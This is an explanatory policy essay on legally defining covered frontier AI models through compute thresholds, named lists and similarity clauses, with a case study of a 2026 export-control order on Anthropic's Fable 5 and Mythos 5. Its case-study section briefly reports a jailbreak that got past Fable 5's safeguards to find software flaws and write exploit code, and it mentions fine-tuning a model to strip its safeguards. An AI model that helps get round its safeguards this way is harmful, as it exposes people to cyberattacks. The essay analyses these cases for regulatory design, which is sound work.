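# Defining covered AI models by their similarity to listed models

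## Thresholds, named lists and similarity clauses

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence place duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents to a regulator, on the developers of a fairly small group of models. These laws usually identify the models by how much computation went into training them, and some also let an authority name models individually. A model can fall outside both rules and still be as capable and dangerous as the models they cover. A *similarity clause* can address this by extending the law to models sufficiently like the ones it already covers. Whether it works depends on how similarity can be defined for software that nobody wrote line by line, and on whether developers can tell in advance if a planned model will be covered.

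### Models, compute and training

A model is a very large set of numbers, called *parameters*, arranged in a structure called the *architecture* (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). A language model takes in text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and uses its parameters in a long series of multiplications and additions to predict the next token. Before training, the parameters are close to random. The training program compares each prediction with the real text, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

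People in the field mostly call these trained numbers *weights*, and legislators have adopted the word. *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's copy, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. Anyone who has both the architecture and the weights has the model. The architecture alone does not determine the model, because two developers can start from the same one and end with very different models if they use different data or stop training at different points.

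*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It is a total and not a speed. The law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares it to the distance a car has traveled, as opposed to how fast the car is going. For many language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

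Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is there because each parameter needs about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training program calculates how to adjust the model. The rule holds for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. A dense model with one trillion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 3.3 × 10^13, or 2 × 10^26 FLOP. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so this training run would take about a million of those chips a week. Newer chips are faster, so fewer would be needed.

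*Pre-training* is the long first phase of training, on broad data. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specific set of data. In 2024 Heim and Koessler wrote that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of. But they also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training, including fine-tuning, can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

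*Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of another. The developer sends many prompts to the stronger model, collects the answers and trains a second, often smaller model to produce similar ones. The second model acquires some of the first one's abilities without containing its weights. A *derived model* is one made from another model's weights or from its outputs.

Researchers compare models' abilities using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One well-known benchmark, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A score also depends on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into bringing out a model's abilities through better prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. More careful elicitation can turn a poor score into a good one for the same weights.

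### Three ways to draw the line

A *compute threshold* covers every model whose training used more than a stated number of FLOP. Compute is an attractive measure because it roughly tracks ability. A model's prediction error falls in a regular way as training compute increases, a pattern described by scaling laws. Performance on practical tasks also rises with compute, though less smoothly. Heim and Koessler add that developers can estimate training compute before they start, that outsiders such as cloud providers can check it, and that a threshold excludes small developers because compute tracks cost. They still recommend it only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look.

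In the European Union, Article 51 of the AI Act (*AI Act Documents*) presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which brings the duties for models with systemic risk. The developer may rebut the presumption, and the European Commission may change the number. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10^26 operations and use it as a definition rather than a rebuttable presumption. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat California's wording almost exactly, including the rule that later fine-tuning counts toward the total. All three states keep their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. California's law has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's and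 Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The second method is for an authority to name particular models, each of which is then a *listed model*. In the EU, the Commission can also designate individual models. Developers of listed models know that those models are covered, but listing takes time. The authority has to learn that a model exists, examine it and reach a decision, and by then the developer may have released the next one.

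A similarity clause can be added to either a threshold or a named list. It extends coverage to any *candidate model* that resembles a *reference model* closely enough. The reference model can be a single covered model or a class of them. New York's original RAISE Act of December 2025 had a similar provision, which, according to Cooley, covered models derived from a frontier model through knowledge distillation. The amendments of March 2026 removed that provision and left only the compute threshold.

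A similarity clause is useful because any simple cutoff errs in two ways. It is *over-inclusive* when it covers models that do not pose the danger the law is about, and *under-inclusive* when it leaves out models that do. Lowering a compute threshold reduces under-inclusion but increases over-inclusion. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes over-inclusion as a compliance tax on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that more than 200 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030. Over-inclusion is already a concern in Europe, where Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold and that the Commission had not committed to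 updating it.

Under-inclusion is harder to count because nobody has to report the models a definition misses. California's legislators anticipated this problem, writing in the opening findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether people can tell, before they begin to train or deploy a model, that the definition will apply to them, how complicated that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold does well on all three criteria. A similarity clause is at a disadvantage because a developer can plan how much compute to use but cannot measure how much a model resembles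 another until the model exists.

### Similar to what, in what respect, by how much, and who decides

Any two language models are similar in some ways and different in others, so the word "similar" has no legal content on its own. A drafter has to specify what a model is compared with, in which respects the two must be alike, how alike they must be, and who decides.

The state laws already contain a clause that specifies nearly everything a similarity clause needs, though it compares reporting rules rather than models. In California, a developer may satisfy the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule instead, if the federal standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own. The clause compares the federal rule with California's reporting section on the requirements for reporting critical safety incidents. "Substantially equivalent" is vague,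 but a state agency, the Office of Emergency Services, decides by regulation which federal rules qualify. Developers can check that decision before they rely on a federal rule, so the vagueness does them little harm.

The same statute also requires a developer to publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. The definitions do not specify which modifications count or how large they must be. Large developers must describe in their published safety frameworks how they determine this, so the company that has to report makes the first judgment. That may be tolerable when the only consequence is another report, but a similarity clause for models would determine whether the law applies at all.

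A similarity clause could compare a model with one listed model, all covered models, or "the most advanced models" at the time. The last group changes as the field advances. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining frontier model* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a frontier model by comparison with models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Under a definition like that, an unchanged model can drop out of the class as time passes and its rivals improve.

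A similarity clause can spread too far if it allows comparison with any covered model, including those covered only by similarity. Suppose the clause covers any model within five points of a covered model on some benchmark. If a model scoring 80 is covered, a model scoring 76 is covered too. A model scoring 72 is too far from the first but close enough to the second, so it is also covered. Repeated often enough, this brings in models that have little in common with the original. The drafter can prevent this by allowing comparison only with models that the threshold or the list covers directly.

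A candidate model can be similar to the reference model in three respects. It may be built like the reference model, with the same architecture or nearly the same weights. It may descend from it through fine-tuning or distillation. Or it may be as capable, whatever its construction and history. Engineering documents and weight files are evidence of the first, training records of the second, and test results of the third.

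A similarity clause needs to specify how similar a model must be to a listed one. For capability, the threshold is an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference in performance at which two models still count as equally capable, such as the five points in the example above. Descent needs a threshold too, since a model trained on only a handful of another model's answers is hardly its descendant.

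Whether a model is similar enough to a listed one could be decided by the developer before training, a regulator after testing, or a court after something has gone wrong. The same wording gives developers very different amounts of warning in each case.

### Five models to test a clause on

A hypothetical law sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The reference model, L, is the trillion-parameter model from the worked example, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. We compare five hypothetical candidates with L.

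| Model | How its developer made it | Training compute | Ability compared with L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | From scratch, with better methods | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Equal |
| B | Small, trained on L's outputs | Far below 10^26 FLOP | Open until someone tests it |
| C | L itself, lightly fine-tuned to remove its safeguards | L's total plus a little | Equal, but without L's refusals |
| D | L's architecture and size, a tenth of the training data | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Much weaker |
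| E | Small | Far below 10^26 FLOP | Equal at finding software flaws, weaker at the rest |

The threshold misses A, B and E. It also excludes D, correctly. On a plain reading, C is a frontier model whose maker is not a frontier developer. C is above the threshold if the original training run counts, as it does under the state laws. But California defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, and someone who downloads L and fine-tunes it on a few chips does neither.

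Lowering the compute threshold only partly helps. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would cover A, but also D. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 would separate the two. Although D is weaker than E at the one thing E does well, no threshold can cover E without also covering D, because D used more compute.

How well a similarity clause works depends on which kind of similarity its drafter picks. A clause based on similar architecture covers C and also D, the only candidate that hardly anyone would want to cover, and it may well miss A. One based on descent from L covers B and C but not A, which wasn't derived from L. One based on equal capability covers A and C, and also B if tests show that it is equally capable.

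Whether E is covered depends on whether models are compared on general ability or on a single dangerous skill. California's legislators listed cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight as a catastrophic risk, which is a reason to care about E. But they limited the law to foundation models, which must be "designed for generality of output". If E's developer built it only for work on software flaws, it would fall outside that definition whatever the threshold.

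## Named models and what counts as the same model

In June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner access to two of its AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The order, which lasted 18 days, restricted the models by name. Both names belonged to one underlying model, so the order is a useful test of what a name covers.

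### Three letters in 18 days

Anthropic released both models on June 9. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 and applied to foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), who was running a script to see when Fable 5 would stop answering, lost access at 9:59 that night.

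Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, uses these letters to tell a single company privately that it now needs a license for a certain kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, and BIS doesn't have to consult the public. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly over semiconductor exports to China, often before a broader public restriction.

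The letter rested on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, found no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person in the world.

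It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt, gets an answer and never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government might reply, the essay notes, that people with access could distill the model. But the regulations don't treat sharing a program's object code, the form a computer runs, as an export to a foreigner inside the United States, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

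Lutnick's second letter, dated June 26, let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a license to organizations listed in an annex, to those organizations' foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models but kept the right to reimpose them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.

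### What the letters called the models

The June 12 letter imposed a license requirement on "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", as quoted in the Harvard Law Review essay. Its instruction to Anthropic uses a shorter phrase, "the Mythos or Fable models", according to the Bloomberg story reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The second letter refers to "the Covered Models", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. None of the passages quoted in these accounts mentions successors, derivatives or comparable models, or describes the two models by training compute, size or test scores. Future models come up only in the promises Anthropic made to get the controls lifted.

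On its own, the shorter phrase "the Mythos or Fable models" is slightly ambiguous. It could include Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to a limited group of cyber defenders in April, or a later Mythos 6. Anthropic read it narrowly and announced that the order did not affect any of its other models. On that reading, the new controls did not cover Mythos Preview, although Anthropic had told its users that Mythos 5 would be comparable to it or somewhat stronger in most cases. Adding "successor" would not have changed this, because Mythos Preview came before Mythos 5.

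The government lost very little by leaving out successors, because if Anthropic had released a Fable 6, Lutnick could have sent another letter the same day. Listing a model usually takes time, but this order came three days after release. A successor clause is more useful in a statute, which legislators can't rewrite every time a developer changes a version number.

### Why these two models and no others

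Officials gave several reasons for the order. According to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official gave a more immediate reason, saying that another company had reported a *jailbreak*, a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, according to Rozenshtein. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own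 evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the facts. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had turned up only minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave test results. The report behind the order came from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

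These tests are good evidence about the jailbreak but much weaker evidence about the model. Anthropic says Mythos 5 has the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world, and Fable 5 has the same capabilities behind its safeguards. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, argues that no AI model has ever escaped jailbreaking, so if Mythos is a serious risk, Fable potentially is too. An official worried about the next jailbreak would therefore compare what the models can do with their safeguards off, and on that measure Mythos 5 ranks first by Anthropic's account. Anthropic instead compared what this particular jailbreak brought out, and on that measure Fable 5 resembled at least eight other models. Anyone drafting a similarity clause has to choose which of these comparisons to use.

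On June 18, four members of Congress, Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, asked the government what principled distinctions the department was drawing among advanced models. In their letter, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether the capability of concern was unique to one developer or model, whether public models, including ones with openly available weights, had the same or a similar capability, and whether the department had tested all models against the same standard. They also asked whether other developers would get equivalent letters.

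Three days earlier, Rozenshtein had written that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities. The government did ask OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, and OpenAI agreed, but there was no published test that other developers could apply to their own models. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could create one by working out which technical parameters the worrying models share. BIS could then publish those parameters, in place of the model names, as a control in a temporary category that export law keeps for newly controlled items.

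### One set of weights, two names

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it explained that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 runs behind *classifiers*, separate AI systems meant to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, and in the rest Fable 5 performs essentially as Mythos 5 does. Mythos 5 runs without the cybersecurity classifiers, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies.

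Anthropic also planned a version for biologists, with the biology and chemistry classifiers removed and the cybersecurity ones left on. The launch announcement describes this version as Fable 5 in one place and as Mythos 5 in another. Under the June 26 letter, an organization on the approved list could have shared it with foreign staff if it was Mythos 5, but Anthropic would have needed to get a license first if it was Fable 5.

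"Model" can mean just the weights and architecture, in which case Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model. It can also mean the whole system that a customer uses, including the classifiers and the fallback to Opus 4.8, in which case they are two. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* calls Fable 5 "a weaker version of Mythos", which is true only in the second sense.

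A law that identifies a listed model by its weights alone is harder to evade, because the developer can't avoid coverage by changing the name or adding a filter. But such a law treats a product with strong safeguards the same as one with none, which gives developers less reason to build good safeguards. Counting safeguards as part of the model rewards developers for building them, but then every change to a classifier arguably creates a new, unlisted model.

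Lutnick's letters mixed the two senses. The first named both products, so the distinction made no difference. The second freed Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, and kept Fable 5 restricted. This makes sense given their intended users, since Mythos 5 was going to a short list of approved organizations and Fable 5 to the general public. The final withdrawal of restrictions came after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cites the diversion risks "now presented by" the two models. Anthropic reported no change to the underlying model, so in the narrow sense BIS released the same model on June 30 that it had restricted on June 12.

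A model's weights can also be used in other companies' products. Customers could reach Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and software companies build their own tools on it. Anthropic could cut all of them off because the weights never left its control. Product names are also a poor guide to which model is in use. When a Fable 5 user asks about chemistry and Opus 4.8 answers, the user is getting an unrestricted model, even though the product is named after a restricted one.

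Versions raise the opposite problem, because a developer can keep a name and change the weights behind it. A *snapshot* is a copy of the weights saved at one point in time, and developers often release several under one product name. A regulator could identify a snapshot exactly by its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. But changing a single parameter out of a trillion gives a completely different hash, so a developer could evade a rule based on hashes with a change no user would notice. A workable rule has to allow for some change and set a limit on how much. California's reporting duty for a "substantially modified version" doesn't specify that limit.

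Anthropic avoided the problem in a rule of its own by covering more than named models. Its new policy of keeping business customers' data for 30 days applies to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and "future models with similar or higher capability levels". This capability-based similarity clause is easy to apply because Anthropic wrote it and decides which of its models qualify.

### Successor clauses and DeepSeek

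Legislators have used successor wording against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose R1 model became popular in the United States in January 2025. The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, a House bill of February 2025, would ban the DeepSeek application from federal devices, along with any successor application or service developed or provided by High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek, or by a company High Flyer owns. The drafters took this wording from the 2022 law that banned TikTok from federal devices, replacing ByteDance with High Flyer. The governors of Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state devices by executive action in early 2025.

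A successor clause like this one doesn't require anyone to measure similarity. It is tied to the developer, so DeepSeek can't avoid it by renaming its app or releasing a new version. But it is unclear what counts as a "successor". A new chatbot that replaces the old one plainly does, but a translation tool from the same company may not. The clause doesn't cover an equally capable app from another Chinese company.

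A copy that someone else runs is a harder case. DeepSeek published R1's weights under a license that lets anyone use and change them. Within days, Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 on their own clouds. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version it had trained further to answer questions that the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. The House bill probably covers none of these. Microsoft's service, for example, is not a successor to DeepSeek's app, and High Flyer doesn't provide it.

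The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 uses a broader description for the military, covering artificial intelligence that DeepSeek or High Flyer developed. This wording should cover an unmodified copy of R1 running on Microsoft's servers, because DeepSeek still developed it. Whether it covers R1 1776 is less certain, because two companies trained that model. The answer depends on how much further training it takes to turn one developer's model into another's.

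Whether leaving out such copies is a mistake depends on what the ban is for. Governor Kathy Hochul justified New York's ban by citing the risk of foreign surveillance and censorship. A copy on an American server sends no data to DeepSeek, which largely removes the surveillance concern, though any censorship trained into the weights remains. If the concern is that a model can help people break into computers, the copy is as dangerous as the original, whoever runs it.

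The same gap would exist if someone stole Fable 5's weights and published them under another name. A clause covering Anthropic's successor products would not apply to the copy, because Anthropic would not be providing it. A clause covering any system that runs the listed model's weights, whatever its name, provider or safeguards, would apply to this copy and to Microsoft's copy of R1. It would not apply to a new model that the same developer trained from scratch, which is the case successor wording handles best, so a drafter who wants to cover both copies and new models needs both clauses.

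## What compute and parameter thresholds miss

A developer can't escape a compute threshold by renaming a model, but a model can fall below the threshold and still be as capable as models above it. Sometimes this happens because the developer arranged the training to keep the official count low. Better counting rules can stop much of this avoidance. It also happens without any evasion, because methods improve over time and the same ability takes less compute. Better counting rules don't help with these efficiency gains, because the count is already correct.

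### The same ability for less compute

Researchers measure efficiency gains by how much the training compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls in a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is a factor of 10 per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. If the requirement falls by a factor of g every year, a k-fold fall takes log k / log g years. Model L used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the threshold, so at Ho's best guess a developer could match it with compute below the threshold in about three and a half months.

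*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites other estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. The high figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. It then averages the slopes using weights chosen by judgment.

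*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) is at the low end of the estimates and relies on training experiments instead of a survey of released models. It compares transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16. According to Epoch AI, the results imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.2 a year at 10^23 FLOP.

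| Estimate | Yearly fall | Time until a 10^26 FLOP ability takes 10^25 | Time until L's ability takes 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2× | 3.3 years | 1 year |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2× | 2.9 years | 10 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 1 year | 3.6 months |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50× | 7 months | 2 months |
| MIRI | 60× | 7 months | 2 months |

All of these numbers are uncertain. The simplest method is to find models that match an earlier model's ability with less compute and fit a line through them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this wherever it can find at least three such models, but a line fitted to three points is unreliable. Ho gives the extreme example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. If the compute needed kept falling at that rate for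 a year, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. Ho also concedes that one of his earlier statistical estimates may be up to nine times too fast, because it assumed that every lab had equally good methods at any given time.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the total gain it extrapolates (on a logarithmic scale) to the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of data. Both changes help more in larger training runs. If that pattern holds, a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP gains less from better methods than the yearly averages suggest, and dangerous abilities will take longer to reach small training runs. But the paper's experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and it extrapolates from there to 10^23, 100,000 times as much compute.

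Part of the measured gain may also come from undercounting compute. Ho thinks much of the progress comes from better data, including data generated by larger models, but researchers usually count only the compute used to train the smaller model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Including it would eliminate some of these gains, though probably not all, since some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress.

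*The Price of Progress* (2025) offers some loose support. It finds that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, and attributes a factor of about 3 to better algorithms after accounting for competition and cheaper hardware. Because these figures measure the cost of running models, they provide little direct evidence about training compute.

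A compute threshold written into a statute becomes outdated even at the slowest rate in the table. If efficiency doubles every year, then after three years developers can match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using about an eighth of the compute. Newer frontier models also don't always use more compute than older ones. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on further training a smaller model. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is about right, GPT-5, OpenAI's best model in August 2025, was below the threshold that California adopted a month later.

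### Four ways to stay under the threshold

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) identifies four techniques that would let a developer deliberately keep the official compute count low, and estimates how much compute each could save. The paper discusses the EU's AI Act and President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

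**Fine-tuning.** A developer could train a model to just below the threshold and then keep training it under the name of fine-tuning. To spare regulators from tracking every small adjustment, one proposal counts fine-tuning only if it adds more than 15% to the model's training compute, which is about the smallest increase that reliably improves a model. In the data behind a well-known scaling law, prediction error varies by about 1% from run to run, so an improvement has to reach about 2% before anyone can be confident that it is real. Under that law, error is proportional to compute^(−0.15), so a 2% improvement takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144 times the compute. The proposal rounds the extra 14.4% up to 15%. A model that started at 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP would cross a threshold of 10^26 after 15% more training.

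This cutoff measures whether a change is detectable, not whether it is dangerous. The authors acknowledge in a footnote that some methods drastically improve performance with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. Newer evidence makes the 15% figure look too generous. Developers fine-tune *reasoning models* to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI cites an estimate that this training improved early reasoning models' results on some science and math benchmarks about as much as ten times more compute would have.

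**Model reuse** covers distillation and two related methods from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and reward. In *kickstarting*, an already trained program guides the training of a new one, which may surpass it. *Reincarnation* uses earlier programs to speed up the training of a new one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about 10.

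The paper's tenfold figure draws on published results that measure different things. One distilled model was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, and another took 50 times less compute. A kickstarted program matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. The paper then assumes that a model ten times smaller takes ten times less compute, which is only true if both models train on the same amount of data. Its one direct comparison between distilled and ordinary models of equal performance shows a saving of 60%, or a factor of 2.5. So 10 is nearer the top of the range than the middle, although DistilBERT's 3% shows that larger savings are possible.

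Where the teacher comes from also matters. Pistillo and Villalobos worry that a developer could start from a model below the threshold and use distillation to reach abilities that would normally take a training run above it. Ho doubts that distillation can do this. Distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing ability, but a developer whose largest model was trained with 10^25 FLOP doesn't surpass that model by distilling it. Another scenario from Pistillo and Villalobos is a more serious risk: the developer trains a large teacher, never releases it, and sells only the small student.

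In **model expansion**, the developer copies the parameters of a trained small model into part of a larger one, then trains the larger model. The larger model learns faster because part of it already works. Published savings range from about 20% to 76%. The top figure is for an image model, and the same technique saved 39% and 60% on two small language models. All of these experiments used far less than 10^26 FLOP.

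**Inference compute.** *Inference* is running a model after training. A model can produce many answers to one question and keep the best, or spend longer on a single answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request can replace about 100 times the training compute. The substitution goes further in math and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more inference can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute. They propose including the training compute replaced this way when counting a model's compute. Under their rule, a 10^24 FLOP model that used 10^14 operations on a request, instead of the usual 10^11, would count as a 10^26 FLOP model.

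These exchange rates come mainly from earlier work by Villalobos and a co-author, and from experiments in which researchers had a model write many solutions and kept the best. In one experiment, making ten times as many attempts on a benchmark improved results as much as using five times the training compute. Repeated attempts work well when a computer can check the answers, but less well for open-ended tasks. The paper also predicted that the higher cost of each request would discourage developers from using extra inference. This now looks too optimistic, because companies have since made extra inference a normal product feature.

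A practical objection to the inference rule is that customers often choose how much compute to spend on a question. If the law adds inference compute to the total, a model could cross the threshold after release because a user changed a setting. It makes more sense to treat inference as part of how testers measure a model than as part of its training history.

Pistillo and Villalobos warn that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure these savings. Multiplying the four numbers together would also be a mistake, because the techniques overlap and nobody has measured them in combination. But the paper does establish that a developer has several cheap ways to get under a threshold that counts only the final training run.

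### Why parameter counts are worse

A threshold based on parameters instead of operations would ignore how much training data the developer used. It would treat L and D the same because they are the same size, though D is much weaker.

*Sparse* models make this worse. In a common type, the mixture of experts, the model contains many blocks of parameters and uses only a few of them for each token. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token. If P counts only the parameters in use, the 6 × P × D rule gives about 6 × 5 × 10^10 × 3.3 × 10^13, or 10^25 FLOP, for training on L's 33 trillion tokens, which is a twentieth of what L took. A law that counts all trillion parameters would overstate the computation behind each answer. Counting only the 50 billion in use would leave out most of what the model has stored, and the developer could lower that number by making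 the blocks smaller.

Developers can also change a model's parameter count after training. The Center for Data Innovation mentions pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little, and sparse upcycling, which turns an ordinary model into a sparse one. Pruning can bring a model below a parameter threshold without much loss of ability, but it does not reduce the compute already used in training, which is a good reason to prefer a compute threshold.

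### What better counting can repair

The easiest fix is to count compute cumulatively across all stages of training. The three state laws do this, as does the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026. The bill sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts both the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". A developer therefore can't avoid the threshold by splitting one long run into two stages.

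The bill mentions neither synthetic data nor teacher models, and it may not cover model expansion either. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. That definition fits the bill's reporting rules but not a count of training operations, because releasing weights takes no training compute and enlarging a model may take a great deal. The regulator could clear this up in its criteria for substantial modifications, which it has 180 days after enactment to write.

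European rules count more compute. Recital 111 of the AI Act, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, includes the compute for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, as long as the purpose is to enhance the model before deployment. But generating synthetic data takes too little compute for this rule to address distillation. At two operations per parameter for each token, L needs 2 × 10^12 × 10^11, or 2 × 10^23 FLOP, to write 100 billion tokens of training text for B. L would have to write 50 trillion tokens, more than its own training data, to reach 10^26 FLOP this way.

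B crosses the threshold only if the count includes the compute used to train L. The law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge interprets the European Commission's guidelines as counting the original model's training compute toward that of a distilled or *quantized* version (one that stores its parameters less precisely). The blog describes these versions as variants of the larger model. That description clearly fits a company's smaller version of its own model, but it less clearly fits a separate model that a rival trained on L's answers after paying for them.

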